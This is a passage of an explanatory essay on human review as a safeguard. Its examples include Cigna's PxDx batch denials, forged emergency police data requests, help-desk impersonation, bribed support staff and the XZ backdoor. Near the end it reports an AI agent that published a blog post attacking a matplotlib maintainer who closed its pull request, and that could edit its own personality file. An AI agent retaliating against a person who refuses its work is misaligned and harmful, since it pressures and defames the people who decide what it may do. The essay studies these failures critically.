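ProPublica does not show how the 1.2-second average was calculated. A later article, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), describes Cigna spreadsheets from January and February 2022 that gave each type of task a "handle time". Cigna said this was the average time its medical directors took to reach a decision. A handle time of 0.02 minutes would be exactly 1.2 seconds. Neither article confirms that the figure came from there, but if it did, it is a standard spreadsheet value and nobody timed the 300,000 denials individually.

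A batch average also doesn't show how a doctor divided the time. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes a minute, and the doctor could spend most of that minute on one odd case. The former doctor's estimate of ten seconds for 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each, would leave much less time for that.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna published a rebuttal in July 2023, *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments*. In a longer statement, Cigna says PxDx never denied anyone care, because patients had already been treated when the bill arrived. According to Cigna, the process covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and paid 94% of the claims it checked automatically, which got money to doctors faster. Its denials made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Doctors who had entered the wrong diagnosis code could correct it and be paid, or appeal, and doctors in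 Cigna's network were not supposed to pass the cost on to patients. Cigna also says the savings went to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna's lawyers defended the doctors' role more directly in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides. They wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without giving another. They said doctors could work quickly because the coverage policies already reflected the medical research. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test under Cigna's policy, and a doctor can quickly see that a claim has none of them.

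This is a reasonable defence of an automatic coding check, since a doctor doesn't need to spend five minutes confirming whether a code is on a list. But the doctor's signature then adds very little, and a patient who reads that a medical director found a test unnecessary will think that someone considered their case. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' account.

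The 94% figure shows that PxDx paid most claims. If that rate held in early 2022, the software checked about 5 million claims in two months and sent doctors only the 300,000 it would not pay. The figure doesn't show whether anyone exercised judgement on those 300,000. Despite the timing of the review, patients who used doctors outside Cigna's network could still receive a bill, and Cigna had warned in its presentation on the nerve test of a "potential for increased out of pocket costs".

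### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that, if doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

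A judge must assume at this stage that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling interprets the plans and the law but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna sends a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and because it had sent none to three of the six patients, he found that PxDx had not handled their claims. Patients can easily be wrong about whether an algorithm was used, since they see only the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have also denied using an algorithm on particular claims, and that it can be difficult to prove they did.

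By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning its staff, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two remaining named patients planned to ask the court in late October to let them represent everyone affected, and arguments on that request would run into 2027. A similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*, shares many documents and witnesses with this one.

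### Targets and defaults

Cigna's doctors had the training to recognise a bad denial and the authority to refuse it. To understand why they might rarely have done so, it helps to look at how Cigna measured their work. Rucker and Armstrong tell the story of Debby Day, a medical director who mostly ruled on more complicated requests than those in PxDx. Nurses prepared the cases and recommended a decision. A monthly spreadsheet, which Cigna shared with more than 70 doctors, gave each of them a score. Cigna would not explain the score, but the journalists found a formula that reproduced it for 87% of the doctors:

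score = (*n*₁ × *t*₁ + *n*₂ × *t*₂ + …) ÷ *h*,

where *n* is the number of cases of each type that a doctor finished, *t* is the handle time for that type and *h* is the time the doctor worked. The handle time for approving or refusing a treatment in advance was four minutes. A doctor who spent all day on such requests and took eight minutes over each would score 50%.

The formula does not measure whether the decisions were right. Day once found that a patient whose test Cigna had refused had toenail fungus, not the sexually transmitted disease listed in the file. Catching such mistakes took time, which lowered her score. In 2020 Cigna told her to raise it to at least 70%, slightly below the median, or risk losing her job. She said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

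Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and doctors' pay does not depend on denials or handle times. But Day's manager had written in a 2019 email that the volume of cases was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

Cigna also argued that pressure to work fast would encourage approvals, because a denial takes more work. Day and another former medical director said denying was quicker, because the nurse had already written the text and the doctor only had to paste it in. Which is quicker probably depends on which decision the system has prepared, and PxDx had prepared the denial. A doctor could agree with 50 denials in one action, but to question one would presumably have had to remove it from the batch and look for the patient's records. A doctor under time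 pressure has a strong reason to accept the default, even without wanting to deny care.

### What a count of signatures hides

Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials and 50 of them are wrong. A careful doctor finds 40 of the mistakes and signs the other 960 denials, while a careless one signs all 1,000. Both can truthfully report that a licensed doctor approved every denial issued, and the careless doctor looks more productive. Other records could tell the two doctors apart, though each type of record has a weakness.

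| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether the doctor had time to read anything | An average hides a long look at one case, and a slow review may still be careless |
| Files opened | Whether the doctor saw more than the software's result | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| Rate of disagreement | Whether the doctor ever overrules the software | A low rate may mean that the software is good |
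| Reversals on appeal | Whether decisions survive a second look | Few people appeal, and the second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake |

The rate at which a doctor disagrees with the software is more informative when the doctor reviews more cases. One Cigna doctor signed about 60,000 denials in a month. If one in 1,000 was wrong and the doctor caught half of those, the doctor should have disagreed about 30 times. A record with no disagreements would be hard to explain unless the software almost never made mistakes. Neither Cigna nor the journalists have published the rate of disagreement.

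A low reversal rate can hide wrongful denials because few patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If the careless doctor's patients appealed at that rate, whether or not the denial was wrong, about 50 would appeal, including two or three of the 50 whom Cigna had wrongly refused. Even if all of those two or three won, Cigna could say that more than 99% of its denials had stood, although 5% were mistakes. In 2021, customers appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that US insurers issued, according to federal data that Rogin reported for PBS.

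Adding test cases with denials known to be wrong would be a better measure, but only if doctors can see enough on their screens to spot the mistakes. Two former Cigna doctors said PxDx claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender, so even a careful doctor who stayed within the system might have missed many errors.

### Rules that require a clinician's judgement

California already allowed only a qualified clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. A newer state law, SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars an AI system, algorithm or other software tool from making such a refusal. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. The words "other software tool" matter because Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Inspectors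 can also check whether the clinician met the law's requirements, since a doctor who never opened the file can hardly have considered the patient's history. According to the law firm Reed Smith, more states are proposing laws on AI in claims review.

In January 2026, the federal government began its own experiment, WISeR, which covers selected treatments in six states under traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, from PYMNTS, explains that private companies use AI to assess requests before treatment, and that a licensed clinician must sign off before any formal denial. Because these decisions come before treatment, they can delay care, unlike those made with PxDx. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* (2026), from Senator Cantwell's office, used data from 16 hospitals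 in Washington state and found that patients were waiting longer.

Longer waits do not show whether clinicians are exercising judgement, since a clinician could still sign a case in two seconds after taking two weeks to reach it. EFF, a digital rights group, has sued for information about the AI systems and doubts that human review is enough protection, partly because of automation bias. The most useful figure would be how often clinicians reject a proposed denial, but neither WISeR nor SB 1120 seems to have produced public data on that yet. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that WISeR could be repealed after a finding by the US government's audit agency, so it may not last long enough to produce much data.

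### Pressure in both directions

The comparison with AI companies is weakest on incentives. PxDx saved money when doctors agreed to deny a claim, even if the savings went to Cigna's clients. A reviewer of flagged chats may be pushed toward either banning or clearing a user. Banning a user loses a customer and may punish someone harmless, while clearing a dangerous user can lead to deaths, lawsuits and bad publicity. The stronger pressure may depend on what went wrong most recently. OpenAI, for example, loosened its criteria for police referrals after its managers reportedly declined to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

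The usual default would also differ from Cigna's. Nearly all flagged conversations are harmless, so a system built to save reviewers time would probably offer them batches to dismiss. Cigna's patients at least received a letter and could appeal, but nobody notifies the possible victim of a user whom a reviewer has wrongly cleared.

A productivity score could do similar damage at an AI company, whatever the company's interests. If the company used Cigna's formula with a handle time of five minutes, a reviewer who spent half an hour calling a university to verify a user's identity would get credit for five minutes. A reviewer who did this all day would score 17%, while colleagues who believed every cover story could easily score 100%.

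## Forged police requests and deceived help desks

Cigna's doctors were under time pressure from their employer, but a stranger can also create it by telling a company that someone will die unless it acts at once. Criminals have used this claim to get customer data from some of the largest technology companies. Others have talked help desk workers into resetting passwords, or paid support staff to copy records. Software usually hasn't flagged anything in these cases, but the employee, like a reviewer reading a suspicious conversation, has to decide whether to believe what someone says about who they are and what they want.

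### Data without a court order

Police in the United States normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get a customer's data from a company, but in an emergency they can ask without one. US law lets a company hand over data voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Apple's transparency report for the second half of 2025. Police might make an emergency request to look for a missing person.

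No judge sees an emergency data request before the company answers it, so the company's reviewer is the last check against a forged one. The company cannot take the data back once it has been sent.

Companies grant most emergency police requests for data. Verizon received more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023 and provided records for about 90% of all law enforcement demands, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Apple received 3,343 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and gave data in 79% of cases. The rate was 91% excluding 433 requests where Apple gave no data for reasons such as having nothing relevant.

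### The 2021 forgeries and later cases

In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police. Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022) cites three people with knowledge of the matter. The hackers apparently sent their requests from hacked police email accounts in several countries, and some requests had forged signatures. One source said the hackers used the data to harass victims, though its main use may have been financial fraud. Meta said it reviews every request for legal sufficiency and blocks accounts it knows to be compromised. Apple pointed to its guidelines, which say it may contact the requesting officer's supervisor.

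The chat platform Discord also fell for a forged request. Discord said it had checked that the request came from a genuine police account. It did, but a criminal was using the account, so checking the account could not reveal that the request was forged.

Three years later the problem was growing. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warned companies that criminals were advertising hacked government email accounts and offering to guide buyers through making fraudulent requests. Krebs on Security found that one seller asked for $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request. The FBI also reported that PayPal had refused a forged request, supposedly about a child trafficking investigation.

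Some forgeries have been crude. 404 Media reported that Verizon gave a victim's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who had posed as a police officer and written from an ordinary ProtonMail address. According to the court record, he then threatened the victim and drove, armed with a knife, to where he thought the victim lived. EFF adds that his request lacked a form the state requires for search warrants and named an officer who did not exist. A reviewer could have learned that the officer did not exist by calling the police department.

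Prosecutors have won some convictions, though the charges often concern other parts of the scheme. In 2025 a court in Brooklyn sentenced two members of a group called ViLE to 27 and 25 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*. They had used an officer's stolen password to enter a federal law enforcement portal, then extorted people with what they found. A Homeland Security official said they had also impersonated police and faked life-threatening situations to get personal information. According to The Record, prosecutors alleged that one of them had posed as an officer to get subscriber data from online services, but the convictions were for computer intrusion and identity theft.

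A real officer can also lie. The Justice Department's *Deputy U.S. Marshal Charged with Unlawfully Obtaining Cell Phone Location Information* describes an indictment accusing a deputy marshal of uploading false documents to a phone-tracking service to locate people he had personal relationships with, and their spouses. If the accusation is true, he would have passed every identity check, because he really was a deputy marshal.

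### Why honest reviewers said yes

Allison Nixon, a security researcher quoted by Claims Journal, said that behind each mistake was "a person trying to do the right thing", and that trust and safety teams had quietly saved many lives because the law let them respond quickly. A company that refused every emergency request would not be fooled by forged ones, but some people would probably die as a result.

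Reviewers hear much more about genuine requests they refused than about forged ones they granted. If a reviewer refuses a genuine request for data about a missing person and that person dies, the police know which company refused. But a company that gives data to an impostor may never find out, and the customer may not either, since companies can withhold the usual notice in an emergency.

Checking the sender is hard because the world has tens of thousands of law enforcement agencies, with different laws and no central system for sending requests. A reviewer in California may not know what a genuine letter from a small police force in another country looks like. Some impostors also build trust slowly. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent who founded the screening company Kodex, told Krebs on Security that an impostor may at first only ask a company to freeze an account. This seems harmless because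 the company hands over no information, but the sender is then familiar when a second request arrives.

Whether a reviewer should stop to check depends mainly on how common forgeries are and how much harm the delay could do. Let *q* be the share of requests that are forged, *k* the share of forgeries the check catches, *d* the chance that waiting costs a life when the request is genuine, *L* the harm of a death and *h* the harm of giving data to an impostor. Checking does more good than harm if

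*q* × *k* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *d* × *L*.

Suppose the check catches 90% of forgeries and the delay causes a death in one genuine emergency in 1,000. If 30% of requests are forged, checking is worthwhile if a wrongful disclosure is at least 1/386 as bad as a death. If only 1% are forged, a wrongful disclosure has to be at least about a ninth as bad as a death. Giving a stalker someone's home address might be that bad, but giving a fraudster an email address probably would not be.

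Kodex told Krebs on Security that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it had processed in a year, about 30%, failed a second level of verification. This is almost the only published figure on how common forged requests are. Some of the 485 may have come from real officers who filled in a form badly or did not reply, and Kodex sells screening, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But its count also leaves out any forgeries that passed. The true share could be well below 30% and still justify a quick phone call to check a request.

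### Police channels at AI companies

AI companies receive far fewer emergency requests than Apple or Verizon, but the number is rising. OpenAI received one in the second half of 2024 and granted it. A year later, it reported ten in six months and disclosed data in one case. For the first half of 2026, it reported 28. Anthropic received none in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's one disclosure in ten requests looks much stricter than Apple's record, but ten requests are too few to show much, and OpenAI does not explain why it refused or was unable to answer the other nine.

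The data could be more sensitive than what the hackers obtained in 2021. A phone number helps a stalker or a fraudster, but months of chatbot conversations may include someone's medical worries, legal problems and plans to leave a partner. AI companies are also contacting the police themselves more often (OpenAI made 200 referrals in one quarter), so their staff will become more used to urgent messages from officers they have never met.

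| Company | How police send a request | What the company asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through Kodex's portal, with a verified government account | The officer's name, the nature of the emergency, why there is no time for a court order, and how the data would help |
| Anthropic | By email | The agency's official email address, a contact's phone number and any legal documents |
| SpaceXSI, formerly xAI | Through its own portal, entered with an official email address | A signed request on official letterhead |

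According to Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests*, the company requires legal process except when someone may be in imminent physical danger. SpaceXSI's guidelines mention no such exception. Having none would protect users from forged emergency requests but could slow down a real rescue.

An official email address is weak proof, because the hackers had one in 2021. A phone number in the request doesn't help much either if the forger answers it. In these policies, none of the companies promises that its staff will call the agency on a number they looked up themselves, or that a second person will approve the release. The companies may do both without saying so.

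A portal is better than an inbox because it can keep a history of requests. Kodex gives a higher rating to officials with a long record of valid requests, and when one client company spots a fake, Kodex can protect the others. But a portal's operator has to decide whom to let in. Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users in a year, and sellers on criminal forums claim to offer access to Kodex accounts. Donahue replied that having an account does not mean a user can send anything. Paganini (2025) reported in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* that in September 2025 Google found a fraudulent account in its own police portal. Google disabled the account and said nobody had used it to make a request.

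### Clorox and Marks and Spencer

Help desks have a similar weakness, since their job is to help people who cannot prove who they are in the usual way. An employee who has lost a password and a phone cannot log in to confirm a request, so someone at the help desk has to decide whether the caller is genuine, usually while other callers wait.

In the best-documented dispute, Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, in a California court in July 2025 over a cyberattack two years earlier. Clorox alleges that an attacker phoned the help desk several times and that Cognizant's staff reset an employee's password and login protections without checking who was calling. Clorox says that its procedures required an identity check and that the attack caused about $380 million in damage. Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for limited help desk services,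 that it had performed them reasonably, and that Clorox was responsible for its own poor cybersecurity.

If Clorox is right, the attacker barely had to deceive anyone, because nobody asked a question that would have required a lie, and training staff to spot clever impostors would not have helped. Cognizant's defence raises the separate point that one reset password should not be enough to stop a large manufacturer from filling orders. Both points can be true. A company that relies on a help desk worker as its last line of defence has usually failed to build the safeguards that should limit the damage when that worker makes a mistake.

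A cyberattack in April 2025 stopped online orders at the British retailer Marks and Spencer for more than six weeks. The company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in through sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. Tata Consultancy Services, which provided IT support to the retailer, said that none of its systems or users had been compromised. That statement does not rule out that one of its workers helped an impostor, because a worker can be tricked into resetting a password without any system being compromised.

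In both cases the companies had outsourced the work. An outside worker is less likely to recognise an employee's voice or know who their manager is, and a contractor may measure its staff by how quickly they close calls. AI companies that use outside moderators could face the same problem.

### The bribes at Coinbase

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid some of its overseas support staff to copy customer records. The theft affected 69,461 people. The records included names, addresses, partly hidden bank details and images of identity documents. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information, and promised to repay customers who had been tricked. It said the staff had no access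 to passwords or customers' funds, and estimated that the incident would cost $180 million to $400 million. TaskUs, one of its contractors, said it had dismissed two employees and believed they had been recruited as part of a wider criminal campaign.

Attackers bribed workers at Coinbase's help desk, so they didn't need to fool anyone there. A bribed worker already knows that the request is improper, so better identity checks or training in spotting lies don't help. The company has to limit what one worker can do and make it likely that someone will notice misuse.

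A bribed reviewer at an AI company could sell conversations in the same way, or could dismiss a flag, which is harder to detect because reviewers dismiss nearly every flag anyway. If a second reviewer checks a random 5% of dismissals, a corrupt reviewer who clears one dangerous conversation has a 95% chance of escaping a check, but the chance of escaping on all 20 of 20 such conversations is 36%. Even when a dismissal is checked, the second reviewer may take it for an honest mistake. Assigning flags at random probably helps more, because an attacker then does not know whom to bribe.

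### How much training helps

Companies often respond to deception by training their staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of that approach, which involved about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing a password or opening something harmful. The researchers sent employees ten harmless imitations over eight months. They randomly assigned employees either to no training or to different kinds of training that appeared when they clicked on a bad link.

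Trained employees failed only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's required annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The content of the email mattered much more than the training. Under 2% of recipients fell for the least convincing email, while about 31% fell for the most convincing. Over the eight months, more than half of the employees clicked at least once.

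One reason is that people ignored the lessons. Most spent less than a minute on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson.

Small improvements also matter less when an attacker needs only one success. If training cut the failure rate from 10% to 8.3%, a message to 19,500 people would still fool about 1,600 of them. According to the Justice Department's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026), a British man conspired to hack into at least a dozen companies by sending text messages to their employees, and to steal more than $11.6 million in virtual currency from individuals. A US court sentenced him to six years in prison in November 2026.

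The hospital study only partly applies to people who review police requests. Reviewers are paid to judge whether a request is genuine and can take longer over it than a nurse who clicks on a link between patients without trying to judge it. Specialised practice with seeded forgeries might therefore work better than the hospital's training did, but there is little reason to expect it to work well enough for a company to skip the phone call.

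### Impersonation with AI

AI makes it easier to write a convincing message for each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system looked up each person online and wrote them a relevant email, and 54% clicked on the link. Emails by human experts also got 54%, and generic phishing emails got 12%. The AI did no better than the experts, but it worked automatically, so a criminal who once had time to study ten targets could now study thousands. The click rate in a real attack today could be higher or lower, because the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study and lost nothing by clicking, and current models are much stronger than those of 2024.

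Voices are no longer good evidence of identity. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners thought a real voice and its AI copy belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a copy as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. These listeners heard short clips and couldn't ask questions, as they could in a conversation. But a help desk worker who has never met the caller has no real voice to compare with the one on the phone.

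Video calls can also fail as a check. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) after a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues. The police said the other people on the call were fakes. The employee had reportedly been suspicious of the first message until the call. Using the call to check was reasonable, but the criminals had set it up, so it was no more independent than the message.

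These results cast doubt on every check that relies on how a request looks or sounds. Following the FBI's 2024 advice to look for doctored signatures and for legal references that don't fit the country will still catch careless forgers, but fewer of them as AI gets better at imitating official documents.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | Against someone deceiving an honest reviewer | Against a bribed reviewer | Delay |
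|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number found independently | Strong | None, if the reviewer can skip the call | Minutes, or hours if nobody answers |
| Digitally signed requests | Strong against forged documents, weak against stolen devices | Weak | Seconds, once agencies have the system |
| Approval by two people | Weak if both read the same document | Strong if software chooses the second person | Minutes, longer at night |
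| Limits on what one person can release | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | None in ordinary cases |
| Logs | Help to find the mistake afterwards | Deter, and help to identify the person | None |

Calling back works against forged letters, hacked email accounts and cloned voices because it depends on who controls the phone line, not on how convincing the request is. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, recommended it after the 2021 forgeries, Android Authority reported. The FBI advises reviewers who are suspicious to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent, and the call to the authority matters most. Answering an incoming call is not a substitute, because scammers often fake the real phone numbers of well-known agencies, according to the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026).

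Calling only when a request seems suspicious is a mistake, because a good forgery doesn't arouse suspicion. Unlike the flags in the invented queue, emergency requests are few enough for a company to check them all. At half an hour each, OpenAI's 28 emergency requests in six months would have taken 14 hours of work. Apple's would take about nine hours a day, and Verizon's would need about 16 people working six hours a day.

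Calling back still delays the response to a genuine emergency. A company could reduce the delay by looking up the numbers of police control rooms in advance, and by giving the data to the control room during the call instead of replying to the email. A forger who had hacked an officer's inbox would then receive nothing, and a real officer would get the answer within minutes. This would not stop a corrupt officer with a cooperative control room, and it would work badly for small agencies where nobody answers the phone at night. The evidence for calling back is mostly indirect. Kodex's second check stopped 485 requests, but Kodex has not published how many of those were forged or how long the check delayed the genuine ones.

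An agency can sign a request by marking it with a secret digital key, and the company's software then confirms that the mark is valid and that nobody has altered the text. In 2021 US senators proposed requiring such signatures on court orders. The proposal would not have covered emergency requests, which have no court order to sign, though police agencies could use the same technology for them. Physical security keys, which protect ordinary logins, have shown encouraging results. Google said in 2018 that it had found no successful phishing attacks on the work accounts of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. But Donahue said that many police forces do not enforce even basic account security, and that he had told the US cybersecurity agency more than a dozen times in nine months about hacked government addresses it did not know about. Apple is introducing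 a portal for authenticated officers, but its security will depend on the security of the officers' own accounts.

Two-person approval is mainly a defence against bribery. If criminals have bribed two of a company's 200 reviewers and software picks the second approver at random, a corrupt reviewer's request has a 1 in 199 chance of going to the other corrupt reviewer. If reviewers can choose their own partners, the rule gives almost no protection. It also does little against a good forgery when both people read the same document. It would help more if one reviewer judged whether the emergency made sense and the other phoned the police agency to verify the request.

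Limits and logs slow down almost nothing, but a simple daily cap may not be enough. If the copying at Coinbase was spread evenly over the four and a half months between the date it gave for the breach and its discovery, the thieves took about 510 customers' records a day. Twenty bribed workers could have done that by opening 26 records each a day, which might look like a normal shift. A better rule would let a worker open a customer's record only when that customer had asked for help. Coinbase's monitoring did work to some extent, since the company said it had already caught and dismissed some of the staff for opening records without a business reason. But they had already seen the data by then, and logs cannot recover stolen data.

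## Software maintainers under pressure from contributors and AI agents

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, use and offer to change. A maintainer is a programmer who knows a project well and decides which outside changes go in. Contributors send each change as a "pull request", and the maintainer accepts it, asks for corrections or closes it. Maintainers also read reports of security flaws and decide which are real. Someone who wants to get harmful code into a project can spend years trying to convince its maintainer, while an impostor who phones a help desk has only a few minutes to convince the worker.

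Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, even when large companies build products on their work. In *The pressure*, Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations, including those in phones, cars, televisions and printers. Hardly anyone who installs a new version reads the code first, so the maintainer is often the last person able to catch a problem. Like the specialist at a DNA company, a maintainer can at least check before anything ships.

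### Two years of useful work at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending him small, useful changes, according to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. One wrote that nothing would progress until XZ had a new maintainer. Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Over the following months, Jia Tan gained the power to approve changes, and by March 2023 was releasing new versions.

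In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ containing a backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands remotely on some Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no part in reviewing XZ, was measuring the speed of other software when he noticed that logins took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and publicly disclosed the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had mostly reached test versions of Linux, which few working servers ran.

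Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan, and no court has heard a case. The accounts that complained had almost no other presence online, so many people who studied the affair suspect they were part of the same plan. This is plausible but unproven, since real users of free software complain in much the same way.

By 2024 Jia Tan no longer needed Collin's approval to make changes, so the backdoor did not have to get past Collin's review. The critical decision was the earlier one to trust Jia Tan with approving changes. Collin made it while he was unwell and strangers were telling him he was letting everyone down, and Jia Tan had been doing good work for months. Most people in his position would probably have made the same decision.

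Long service is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Suppose that one newcomer in a million is carrying out a plan like this and will see it through, and that one honest newcomer in 50 stays for two years. About one in 20,000 of those who stay is then an attacker, which is 50 times the rate among newcomers, because most honest people leave and a determined attacker does not. A maintainer would still be wrong to suspect any particular helper, and suspecting all of them would soon drive them away.

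Because the code was open, Freund could read it and find the cause of the delay. But he only looked because the backdoor was slow, and a faster one might have gone undetected for much longer.

AI companies face a milder version of this problem. A reviewer who looks up a flagged account and finds two years of ordinary laboratory questions will tend to trust its owner, and a patient user could build that history on purpose. But a chatbot user can't normally take over the review, the way Jia Tan did. A corrupt reviewer who first worked honestly for a year would be a closer parallel.

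### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Complaints from several accounts over several months wore Collin down. In February 2026, a single AI agent pressured another maintainer within hours of being refused.

Willison (2026), a programmer writing as the incident unfolded, describes how an account called crabby-rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. The request addressed a task marked as suitable for beginners and offered a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it after seeing that it came from an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a roughly 1,100-word blog post it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

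In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gave two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to protect its volunteers' time. Shambaugh had also written the task description so that a newcomer could learn from the work, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

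The attack persuaded some people, although it did not get the code accepted. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to the agent's post rather than his own account or the original discussion. He spent hours that day writing a reply. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to withdraw the article.

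It is still uncertain how much of this a human directed. The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later, and the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes their statement. They had set the agent up with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own online accounts, and told it to find bugs in scientific software, send fixes and blog about its work. When it reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the complaints they told the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the post.

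The agent also had a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions, to push back, not to "stand down" and not to be unpleasant. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they did not know when some of the combative lines were added. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's activity supports the first explanation. According to the third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. But the operator could have sent it a message at any time during that period. Nobody outside has seen the operator's messages to the agent,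 and the operator could have invented the statement and the file.

Some commentators were more sceptical. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* pointed to an earlier post on the agent's blog that looked like a template. That post fits the operator's later admission that they had told the agent to blog, but it doesn't show that anyone chose Shambaugh as a subject. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers need findings of machine autonomy to keep their funding and public attention. That incentive is a good reason to check such claims carefully, but it applies less to Shambaugh, a volunteer who was sorting pull requests for a chart library.

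A human certainly built the agent, gave it accounts and barely supervised it. Whether a human also wanted the attack matters a great deal for assigning blame, but much less for the next maintainer who is targeted. Shambaugh's first post, which is also in the AI Incident Database, called the episode an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". He later pointed out that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. That person could also use agents to play the impatient users who pressed Collin, or the patient helper.

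Reviewers at AI companies have some protection from this pressure because users rarely learn who read their conversations. Maintainers, however, work under public names, and anyone can look up what else they have written.

### The flood of reports at curl

The curl project has struggled with the number of invalid security reports it receives, rather than with malice. From 2019 it paid rewards for reports of security flaws, spending a little over $100,000 on 87 real ones. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to about 5% by July 2025, when Stenberg wrote *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By then, about a fifth of all reports were "AI slop", plausible-looking text about flaws that did not exist.

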